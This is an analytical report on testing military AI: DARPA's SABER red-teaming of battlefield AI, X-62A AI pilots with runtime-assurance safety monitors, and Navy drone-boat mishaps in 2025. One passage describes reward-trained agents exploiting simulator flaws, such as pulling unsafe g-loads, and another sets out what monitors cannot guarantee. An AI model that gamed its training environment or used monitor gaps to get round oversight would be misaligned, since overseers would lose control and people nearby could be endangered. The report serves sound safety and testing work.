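DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that organisers will vary what the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none. This should help separate weaknesses that any enemy could exploit from those that require a stolen copy of the software. The attackers can learn from one assessment to the next. Their score also depends on whether they degrade the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle, so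 the exercises test more than the AI component.

The team is still less free than the Marines were. It must achieve its effects through the AI, so it may not, for example, interfere directly with the steering. The programme excludes generative models and the hostile text that attackers can feed to AI agents. The attackers will give feedback to the owners of the defending systems, but the programme does not cover improving those systems, whereas in a war both sides would adapt.

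#### Scoring the attackers

DARPA measures the team's effectiveness as

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the three weights θ add to one. DARPA wants effectiveness to exceed its level at the first event by 10 per cent by month three, 20 per cent by month six and 40 per cent by month nine.

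Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h, and the weights are 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost. (These figures are invented.) The team could reach the 40 per cent target in two very different ways:

| | First event | More damaging attack | Quicker, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed under attack | 12 km/h | 6.7 km/h | 12 km/h |
| P | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| T and C | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.1 each |
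| Effectiveness | 1.79 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Including time and cost makes sense because an attack that takes a month to prepare is a smaller threat than one that takes an hour. But a commander can't tell from the combined score whether the vehicle will crawl or merely slow down, so the three parts need to be reported separately.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, programme manager Bastian (2025) gives the programme's hypothesis that a team with the new techniques can assess battlefield AI "more effectively than a team without them". The planned comparison is weak evidence for this because the attackers use existing tools in the first event and new ones later, but by month nine they will also have had eight months to get to know the system. A second team with the old tools and the same practice would separate the effect of the new tools from the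 effect of familiarity.

#### Where the programme stands

The contracts came almost a year after the call for proposals. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of an official notice, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

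If the 24-month schedule began in February, three of the four ground-vehicle events should have taken place by the end of November, and the drone exercise would start in March 2027. No results appear to be public yet, and some may never be, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication.

There is a clear reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of successful attacks would help an enemy. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the attackers were competent. Through such checks, researchers discovered that many published defences were weaker than claimed. In Europe, Sofia and colleagues recommend introducing adversarial testing for defence software in 2026 and 2027, followed by an open robustness benchmark by 2029. An open benchmark would let outsiders make these checks, but opponents could study it too, so testers would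 still need unpublished attacks.

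## From simulator to aircraft: AI pilots in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2019, tests AI components against an opposing fighter pilot who reacts within seconds. The components, which the programme calls agents, learned air combat largely by trial and reward in simulators. Since December 2022 they have also flown a real jet, the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and a safety pilot on board can disconnect the agent.

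### From simulated dogfights to a crewed opponent

ACE started with simulated F-16s, in a competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, describes close-range practice fights against agents supplied by DARPA, other finalists' agents and expert pilots. The competition ended in August 2020, when the winning agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The AI won all five fights, according to Defense News (2024), but the agents had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

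DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft next, but *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) explains that the X-62A let the programme skip this phase and save a year or more. The agents still had to pass several stages on the ground. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists simulation with the agent's software, simulation with the agent running on real aircraft equipment (hardware in the loop), and then live flight.

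The first flights, 12 by the Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) count, took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents fought computer-generated opponents at close range, while agents from AFRL's own programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. A simulated opponent cannot collide with the jet, so the team could test how an agent controlled a real aircraft before adding a second aircraft.

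After another round of flights in April 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks in September. The agents first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, gave the closing speed as 1,200 miles per hour, according to The War Zone. At that speed, two aircraft flying straight at each other close a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot could hardly have been the only protection against a collision.

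The Air Force's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Defense News dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, a period that includes the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights, which fits the official account less well. The changes average nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but this is a crude measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining a neural network can completely alter its behaviour without changing a line of code.

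#### What officials reported

The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a DARPA video in which a speaker reports that the campaign had no violations of the training rules, which set, for example, the distance pilots must keep from each other. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The X-62A also has automatic "safety trips", which prevent dangerous manoeuvres, collisions and unauthorised use of weapons. None of these accounts gives the number of times a trip stopped an agent. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the clean record was due to the agents' own flying rather than the safety trips.

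Officials also withheld the number of dogfights the AI won, citing national security. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. That is a reasonable aim for a first trial, but the public has evidence about safety and almost none about fighting ability.

Shield AI, one of the developers, has disclosed part of its standard for deciding that an agent was ready to fly. In *Autonomy for the World*, the company says it expects an agent to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it starts on the attack and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those it starts on the defensive. The company does not report how the agents scored in the air. Its co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that its AI pilot wins 99.9 per cent of engagements, but the figure means little without knowing the opponents, the starting positions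 and whether the fights were simulated.

### Why the aircraft differed from the simulator

Hefron said in 2023 that the first flights had shown "some differences" from the simulated results, and Valpiani later said there were many. Researchers call such differences the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap, and they have several causes.

A simulator calculates the aircraft's movement from equations that simplify the behaviour of the air, the engine and the controls. Small errors in these equations add up over time. In a hypothetical example, a simulated jet turns at 15 degrees a second and the real one turns 1 per cent more slowly. After 20 seconds, their headings differ by 3 degrees. At a range of 3,000 feet, that moves the aim point by about 157 feet, roughly three times the length of an F-16. An agent can correct for such an error if it monitors the result of each command, but not if it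 has learned to rely on the exact timing of the simulated turn.

Delay has a similar effect. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, a position that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by 176 feet. Noise is also a problem because agents need to know the opponent's speed. If two position readings taken a tenth of a second apart can each be wrong by 20 feet, the speed calculated from them can be wrong by as much as 400 feet per second. An agent trained on exact positions may then react to a turn the opponent never made.

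The September dogfights avoided most of the sensing problem. Both jets carried pods that exchanged their positions and movements by data link, so the agents did not have to find the F-16. Hefron pointed out that these data were noisier than in a simulation, though they were still far better than the data a pilot would have on an enemy. Search, a test pilot, notes that such data amount to fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors can produce megabits a second. Search also lists what can go wrong: warning receivers report threats that are not there, infrared cameras lose a target that contrasts too little with the sky, and without satellite navigation an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour. Half an hour of that drift is about 2,400 feet, more than the distance between the jets in their closest passes.

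#### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent that learns by reward will use any tactic that scores well in the simulator, including one that would fail in reality. Hefron said the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. An F-16 is built for turns of about 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. In a simulator without that limit, an agent could learn to pull 12 g, which would turn it about a third faster at the same speed, and win by turning inside every opponent. A real aircraft might break up in such a turn. Engineers added the limit before the flights.

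This was a missing rule, which engineers can fix once they think of it. An error in the simulator's equations is harder to find. If the simulator slightly understates the speed lost in one kind of turn, training will favour that turn. A human pilot would probably notice that it felt wrong, but the agent has no experience of a real aircraft to compare it with. Public accounts of ACE do not describe an agent exploiting such an error.

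During early flights, human pilots reported a related problem, which was that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to range, and engineers added the limit to the training. According to Shield AI, precision and safety improved in the next tests.

### Checking the simulator

To check a flight simulator, engineers fly planned manoeuvres, record the pilot's or agent's commands and the aircraft's response, and feed the same commands into the simulator. The simulator passes if the difference between its response and the aircraft's is within an error limit set beforehand. If it fails, they adjust its equations and check it on manoeuvres not used for the adjustment. The X-62A flights helped check the simulator as well as test the agents. AFRL reports that the flight data were used to improve both the algorithms and the aircraft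 models.

Physics gives some reason to trust the simulator between tested points, as it does for an aircraft's flight envelope. This reason is weak near a stall, where airflow can change abruptly.

Training can lead an agent to fly more often in conditions where the simulator is wrong. Suppose engineers check a simulator at 100 combinations of speed, height and turn, and it is accurate at 98 of them. If errors are equally common elsewhere, an aircraft that flew at random would spend about 2 per cent of its time in conditions where the simulator is wrong. A trained agent might spend half its time in them if the errors make its tactics more successful. Each retrained version may also use different manoeuvres, in conditions that earlier validation flights did not cover. Engineers therefore need to identify the conditions the new agent flies in during simulation and compare the simulator with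 the aircraft in those conditions.

Researchers have tried two ways of narrowing the gap. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that more of what an agent learns carries over when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from Norway's defence research establishment, describes training the same agent in several different simulators in the hope of making it more robust. Using several simulators should help with errors that differ between them, but not with an error they share, such as a missing data-link delay.

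### Runtime assurance, step by step

In 2024 Valpiani said there was no civil or military route to certify a machine-learning agent for flight-critical systems. Runtime assurance partly avoids the problem by restricting the agent instead of proving that it is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual design, Simplex, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified controller, a monitor, and a mechanism for switching between the controllers.

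Suppose an agent must stay above 10,000 feet, the minimum that Shield AI gives for its dogfights. (The rest of the example is invented.) The backup controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at 4 g. A switch at exactly 10,000 feet would be too late for a jet in a dive, so the monitor has to predict how much height the recovery would use:

height lost = V × sin γ × t + (V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

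V is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the time before the pull takes effect, g the acceleration of gravity and n the strength of the pull in g. The first term is the height lost during the delay, and the second is the height lost in the pull-up itself if the speed stays constant. At 800 feet a second, with a delay of one second and a pull of 4 g, the results are:

| Dive angle | Height lost | Lowest height at which recovery can begin |
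|---|---|---|
| 10° | 240 ft | 10,240 ft |
| 30° | 1,270 ft | 11,270 ft |
| 60° | 3,760 ft | 13,760 ft |

The system then repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor reads the height, speed and dive angle, and calculates where the jet would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. It calculates the lowest point the jet would reach if the backup took over from there.
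4. If that point is above 10,000 feet, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over and pulls up.

In a 60-degree dive, the system would take control from the agent just above 13,760 feet, while in a 10-degree dive the agent could keep flying almost to 10,200 feet. Once the jet is safely level, the system can return control to the agent or end the test.

Mathematicians can prove that this rule works. At the start, the backup can keep the jet above the floor. The monitor allows a command only if the backup could still do so afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over while the jet still has enough height. The jet therefore never reaches a point where it cannot avoid breaking the limit. The proof covers every possible command from the agent, so engineers do not need to understand the neural network that produces them. The proof depends on a correct model of the aircraft,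 accurate measurements and a backup controller that works.

#### Flight tests of a safety monitor

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of such a system on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system blends the two controllers instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The value of λ is close to zero when the jet is well inside its limits and rises to one at the edge of the region from which it can recover. Suppose the pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down and the backup commands 1.5 g. With λ at 0.2, the jet receives 0.7 g and follows the pilot fairly closely. With λ at 0.9, it receives 1.4 g and starts to pull up.

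The team completed 14 test scenarios in five flights. In one, a pilot deliberately tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the jet between them. In others, the pilot tried to break through the floor and the boundary of a closed area at the same time. Trying to break the limits tests the system much harder than normal flying does. However, people gave all the commands, and an agent might send patterns of commands that no person would.

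The tests also showed where the real jet behaved differently from the mathematical model. The team tried to keep the forces on the jet between 0.2 and 4 g by restricting the commands, which works in the model because the modeled jet never overshoots a command. The real jet exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Near the floor and ceiling it also bobbed up and down while the pilot and the backup gave conflicting commands, and in some tests it lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest extra margins and further limits to address these problems. A proof about the model is therefore strong evidence about the real aircraft only if the margin is larger than the difference between the two.

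### What a monitor cannot guarantee

Whether runtime assurance can guarantee a claim depends on what the monitor can measure and whether a safe backup exists.

| Claim | What the monitor needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above a set height | Height, speed, dive angle | Yes, within the accuracy of the model and sensors |
| Stays inside the test area | Position, speed, heading | Yes, on the same conditions |
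| Stays 1,000 feet from another jet | The other jet's position and possible manoeuvres | Only if the other pilot stays within the assumed limits |
| Fires only inside an approved area | Its own position and the state of its weapons | Yes for the place of firing, but not for what the weapon hits |
| Attacks the right target | The target's true identity | No |

For the last claim, the monitor would need a reliable way to identify the target. If the aircraft had one, it could use that instead of the AI recogniser. A second recogniser can catch some mistakes, but the same decoy may fool both. Holding fire is the obvious backup and prevents a wrong attack, but it could leave the aircraft's own side unprotected. The monitor can require a person to approve each attack, although the Patriot shootdowns show that approval does not ensure correct identification.

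*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters protect the vehicle, for example from collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command would make the mission impossible. Its monitor checks whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A combat aircraft could use the same idea to keep enough fuel to return home. A computer can calculate these conditions from known quantities, but it can't determine in the same way whether a radar contact is an enemy bomber.

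### Retesting after a software release

Runtime assurance makes it practical to change an agent often. AFRL reports that its team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, and an official credited the safety-trip system with making this possible. The proof of the height limit does not depend on the agent, so it still applies after an update if the monitor, the backup and the aircraft are unchanged. A new version of the monitor needs its own tests.

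Evidence about how well the agent fights does not carry over when the agent is updated. Suppose the old version wins 900 of 1,000 simulated fights and the new one wins 920. The new version may have won 60 fights that the old one lost, and lost 40 that the old one won. If most of those 40 began with the opponent behind, the update has weakened the agent's defence even though it wins more often overall. To see this, testers have to run both versions through the same scenarios and list every result that changed. They also need to run each version several times because, as Valpiani says in Prince's *The AI Test Force*, a machine-learning agent can give two completely different outcomes for the same request.

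The ACE agents were reprogrammed almost daily, so the programme's 21 flights were mostly evidence about different agents. A sensible retest would start by running the new version through every past scenario in simulation, including any found by earlier searches for failures. The new version would then run on the aircraft's hardware and fly a few of its predecessor's manoeuvres, so that engineers could compare the two directly.

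Lockheed Martin reports a similar pace in Have Remy, a project in which agents on the X-62A practised evading missiles. According to The Aviationist (2026), the company said its engineers developed, debugged and tested updates "in hours". The speed of testing doesn't show how many old scenarios each update had to pass. Each update gave the team a definite moment to retest, but a team using an AI system that changes through its memory or a supplier's update may not have one.

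### Real sensors and new aircraft

In 2025 Search said that the X-62A's tests of air combat still lacked real sensors, contested surroundings, uncooperative opponents and missions beyond air-to-air fighting. The Have Heat project addressed the first gap in April 2026, when agents used live data from an infrared pod under the jet to find and intercept a T-38 trainer. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. The Air Force did not disclose the tests until 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

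This was an advance on the dogfights of 2023, in which the F-16 transmitted its own position. The announcements do not give the number of attempts, the weather, the distances or how hard the T-38 manoeuvred to escape, and the sensor data are classified. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded and were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 10.5 per cent for intercepts of that kind.

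A parallel project, Have Holidays, installed an agent from an outside developer and tested stricter safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the teams completed all ground testing for both projects within three months. A later upgrade will add a radar.

The Air Force has also begun moving this work from the X-62A to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an F-16 with an added autonomy kit, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA's next programme will use these jets to test several agents together in fights beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how the agents perform and how far people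 can trust them.

The planned uses include Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force hopes to field the first by 2030. In July 2026, pre-production examples of two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, took part in an operational test at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where the Air Force is developing tactics for them. The War Zone's account gives no results for their autonomy software. The Air Force expects people to authorise lethal attacks for the foreseeable future, and expects F-22 pilots to be the first airborne controllers. The drones will have no safety pilot on board, so if the link to the controller fails, an automatic monitor may be the only way to override the agent.

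## US Navy drone boats, 2025: trials of complete systems at sea

The small drone boats that the US Navy tested off California in 2025 had no safety pilot on board. They were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme that began in 2023 and was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. BlackSea Technologies built one of the boats, the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and L3Harris and Anduril supplied rival software to steer it. Saronic, a competing boatbuilder, brought its own boat, the Corsair. The Navy was therefore testing combinations of separately developed products. At least three of these tests went wrong between May and July.

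### What happened in May, June and July

In May the Navy was launching 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts this account from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes the same investigation, puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen.

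Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril confirmed a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats ashore, and said engineers fixed it before testing resumed. Accounts differ on how dangerous the event was. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Both accounts could be right, since an exercise can be risky even if nobody is injured.

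Idling is sensible when one boat in open water receives a command it can't accept, but it became a hazard when many boats were adrift overnight near other vessels. The backup controller in a runtime assurance system has the same weakness, because it is safe only in the surroundings its designers planned for.

On 23 June a drone boat capsized the support boat towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor, and the support boat's captain ended up in the water. The Navy attributed the capsizing to an "inadvertent command" that started the drone's engine, according to its statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault caused the command, and would not confirm that the drone was a GARC.

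Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives more detail. According to Manson, the boat was a GARC running L3Harris software, and an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked its autonomy mode. That mode required the boat to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to the towboat. The GARC sped off, swerved from side to side and overturned the towboat. It then headed back towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his vessel between the drone and the man in the water. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

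In July 2025 one drone boat stalled during a test, and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix the software. Reuters revealed the collision in August and obtained videos of it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes the moving boat hitting a wave, rising out of the water and riding over the other's foredeck. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

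A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July incidents were caused by software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This claim comes from one anonymous source, though the part about June fits Manson's account. Two other people said the Pentagon had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million. The company stood by its product, and the pause does not prove that its software was at fault.

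| | Confirmed by the Navy, a company or video | Reported by others | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Boats idled and crews towed them ashore | Anduril's staff misguided the military; safety violations | Software fault |
| June | A towed drone's engine started and it capsized the towboat | A dock operator's message unlocked autonomy mode | Human error, software and communications |
| July | A moving drone boat hit a stationary one | The stationary boat had a software fault | Human error, software and communications |

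None of these accounts attributes a failure to a learned component such as an image recogniser. Such a fault is hardest to rule out in the July collision, because nobody has publicly explained why the moving boat did not steer clear. Its sensors may have missed the stalled boat, its software may have misjudged what that boat was doing, or an outside command may have overridden its collision avoidance.

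### Five stages at 99 per cent

Suppose a drone boat has to detect nearby vessels, choose a route, send a command, have the boat's controller accept it, and turn the rudder. (The figures in this and the next few examples are invented.) Each stage works on 99 per cent of missions. If failures are independent, the whole chain works on

0.99<sup>5</sup> = 95.1%

of missions, so about one mission in 20 fails even though every component has an excellent score.

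In a chain, shared causes of failure can improve this figure. The chain works 99 per cent of the time if all five stages fail on the same missions, and 95 per cent of the time if no two stages fail on the same mission. Independent failures therefore give close to the worst possible result, as long as each stage achieves 99 per cent inside the complete system.

However, even if each stage works on 99 per cent of missions on average, all of them may be less reliable under the same condition. Suppose the enemy jams one mission in ten, and each stage works on every unjammed mission and on 90 per cent of the jammed ones. Each stage still averages 99 per cent. If the stages fail independently under jamming, all five work on 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59 per cent of jammed missions. The chain then works on 96 per cent of missions overall, but on only 59 per cent for a crew that faces a jammer every day.

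Shared causes do the most damage when a fleet or a backup relies on failures being independent. If each of 30 boats had a 95.1 per cent chance of working, and failures were independent, the Navy should have expected one or two failures at a launch. The chance of 12 or more would be less than one in 100 million. More than a dozen boats idled in May, which suggests a common cause, as one would expect of boats running the same software. A launch of three boats might have exposed the fault and left far fewer boats to tow, unless the fault appeared only when many boats were connected at once.

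#### When every component passes and the system fails

The exact rule for a chain of stages is

P(all work) = P(S<sub>1</sub>) × P(S<sub>2</sub> | S<sub>1</sub>) × P(S<sub>3</sub> | S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>) × …

Each factor after the first is the chance that a stage works on the actual output of the earlier stages, given that those stages worked. But a component test usually measures the chance that the stage works on inputs its own developers prepared.

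The reliability of a combined system can be completely different from the figure obtained by multiplying its components' reliabilities, such as 99 per cent by 99 per cent. Suppose the autonomy software sends speeds in knots and the boat's controller reads them as metres per second. A command for 20 knots, about 10 metres per second, makes the boat try to go almost twice as fast. Both products pass all their own tests, because each meets its own specification, but the combination fails on every mission.

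The June incident seems to have involved a subtler mismatch. Keeping 80 metres from other objects is a reasonable rule at sea, and the software could have passed every open-water test of it, but a boat under tow probably could not obey it. The designers had assumed that nobody would switch on autonomy mode in the harbour, and the boat's safety depended on a lock that one message could release.

After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. Suppose an operator sends the wrong message on one tow in 1,000, and someone leaves the button in the wrong position on one tow in 100. If the mistakes are independent, both happen on one tow in 100,000. But a rushed launch makes both mistakes more likely. If the button is in the wrong position on half of the tows where the operator sends the wrong message, both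 happen on one tow in 2,000, 50 times as often. Testers therefore need to watch real crews launch boats under time pressure rather than multiply the two error rates.

### What integration tests have to cover

The May and June incidents occurred during launching and towing, and the July collision occurred while officials were dealing with a fault. Scenarios drawn only from the boats' intended missions, such as patrols, could represent those missions perfectly and still include none of these situations. The operating domain for a complete system has to include time at the dock, towing, launch, recovery and the period after something breaks.

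The Pentagon's AI office lists two frameworks on ai.mil for planning this kind of work, one for integrating systems and one for integrating systems with their human users. It also tells project teams to ask how they will feed test results back into the system and share them across the organisation. Manson writes that rival companies began to share safety lessons after the capsizing.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls for testing throughout development, with testers involved early enough to influence both the design and the plan for how troops will use the system. Testers should check that each requirement is testable and that the programme can realistically carry out the tests. The guidebook emphasises behaviour that emerges only when parts work together, how people and machines cooperate, and "calibrated trust", meaning that operators trust a system about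 as much as its performance warrants.

Testers applying this to the boats would send each boat every command in every operating mode and check that it refuses the commands it is supposed to refuse. They would cut the link between the autonomy software and the boat, delay messages on that link, and stop one boat in front of another. They would also ask the towboat captain which mode the drone was in and see whether the captain could stop it. In Manson's account, the captain had no way to take control.

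Every combination of products needs its own tests. Two types of boat, three autonomy packages and two control stations make 12 combinations, and an update to one autonomy package affects four of them. Automated tests on land can repeat most of the checks on messages and modes, so trials at sea can concentrate on waves, radio range and crews.

The guidebook treats AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software, which testers can check with standard methods, and gives special advice mainly for machine learning. The distinction is reasonable, but the boats are an example of how it could lead a project team to focus on the image recogniser, because it contains the AI, and miss a lock that opens on a single mistaken message.

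### The case for fielding early

Anduril defends its record by arguing that large events that bring together products built on different assumptions are the right place for such faults to appear. It says its engineers run thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot". Hart, in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, likewise argues that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield. Both are right about testing, and the May fault did surface in an exercise rather than a war. But their argument supports harder tests and does not by itself justify giving troops a system before the tests are finished.

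That argument rests on the fact that a test range has no real enemy. Anduril has sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine since 2022, including Altius, which can carry munitions, and Ghost, a reconnaissance helicopter. Anduril says both struggled early in the war against Russian electronic warfare, which cut the effective hit rates of many drones to between 10 and 15 per cent. Its engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units, watched the drones in use, installed updates and checked whether the updates helped. They substantially redesigned Ghost, and the company says the new version, Ghost X, met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US tests against electronic warfare.

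Suppose a drone hits its target 80 per cent of the time on a test range (an invented figure) and 15 per cent of the time at the front. In ten attacks at the front, it would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting three times or fewer. If its hit rate there were really 80 per cent, the chance of so few hits would be less than one in 1,000. Ten attacks would therefore reveal an overestimate that years of testing without realistic jamming might miss.

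Waiting also leaves troops to fight without the system while the enemy's methods change. According to Chomsky, Anduril argues that troops gain far more from an "85 percent solution" now than from a perfect one that arrives too late. In December 2025 GAO noted that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. By then, the jamming that took engineers months to overcome in Ukraine would have changed many times.

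GAO also found that Pentagon test policy does too little to encourage repeated cycles of testing and improvement. The policies require iterative test plans for software programmes, but not for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapons. They also generally do not require testers to collect users' views throughout development. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that programmes historically received findings only after the final test report was signed, which delayed repairs.

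GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was that the Navy's test plans include formal agreements for continuous feedback from users. The Navy replied that its policy already tells programmes to consult fleet operators. GAO answered that this falls short of an agreed process for getting users' input throughout testing. The Navy also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late.

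These findings support early fielding less than they may appear to. In the commercial practice that GAO recommends, a company first delivers a basic product that is already fit for use and then improves it. Testers join before the design is settled, so they do more work at the start. A November 2025 Pentagon memorandum, issued after the cuts to the independent test office, calls for more adaptable testing but also less oversight of it. GAO had not assessed the memorandum's effects.

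### What early use can hide

Engineers get a biased sample of failures in the field because they may never recover the recordings from lost drones. Suppose an army sends out 100 reconnaissance drones, 70 return, and 63 of those have found their targets. The success rate in the recordings is 90 per cent. If the 30 lost drones found nothing, the true rate is 63 per cent, and engineers could probably learn most from the missing recordings. Attack boats destroy themselves when they succeed, so engineers may get no recordings back at all.

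Units also tend to use a system in conditions where they expect it to work. Anduril reports that an army brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in exercises than units without it, without saying what was measured. The brigade may also have differed from the other units in its training or missions, so the whole difference can't be credited to the drone.

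Some failures become public late or never. Reuters disclosed the July collision a month later, and only because people leaked videos. The AI Incident Database published *Incident 1561*, its entry on the June capsizing, about a year after the event. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss how Anduril's equipment had performed, which they treat as restricted information. Internal records may be much better, since the sailors' warning about the May launch came from a routine follow-up report. But other manufacturers and outside researchers do not see such reports, so they cannot learn from them.

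The people put at risk may have had no part in deciding to accept that risk. The captain who went into the water in June, for example, was towing a boat out of a marina. In August 2025, according to The Daily Upside, an Anduril interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Both accidents happened in tests, where organisers can at least clear the area and keep rescuers nearby. In combat, civilians may not know that a system is being tried out near them, and a mistaken attack may leave nobody able to report it.

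Ukraine's experience may also apply only partly to the American boats. According to Reuters, Ukraine's sea drones are mainly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, whereas the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command and may cost a few million dollars each. Ukraine has shown that engineers can quickly change drones in response to an enemy, but this is weaker evidence about whether autonomous boats can coordinate with each other, which is where the California trials had problems. Altman (2026), in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, warned in December against adopting lessons that do not fit the way American forces fight. Distance is another difference, because Ukraine has fought mostly in the Black Sea, close to its own coast, while the US Navy must move and supply its boats across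 oceans.

### When early fielding is easier to defend

After the California trials, American forces used three Corsairs in July 2026 to attack a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*. That month the Navy also confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise, Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*. A year earlier, according to Manson, Replicator's creators had not been comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat. A Corsair has since rescued an F-16 pilot who came down near the Strait of Hormuz.

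This progress suggests that the faults of 2025 did not make the idea unworkable, but it provides little evidence about reliability. Even if all three Corsairs performed perfectly in Iran, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

Early fielding is easiest to justify when failures are common enough to find quickly, obvious when they happen, and do little harm. A reconnaissance drone that gets lost under jamming over empty ground meets all three conditions. Its operator knows at once that something is wrong, the army loses only a machine, and engineers can try a correction within days. The case is stronger if the alternative is to send a soldier.

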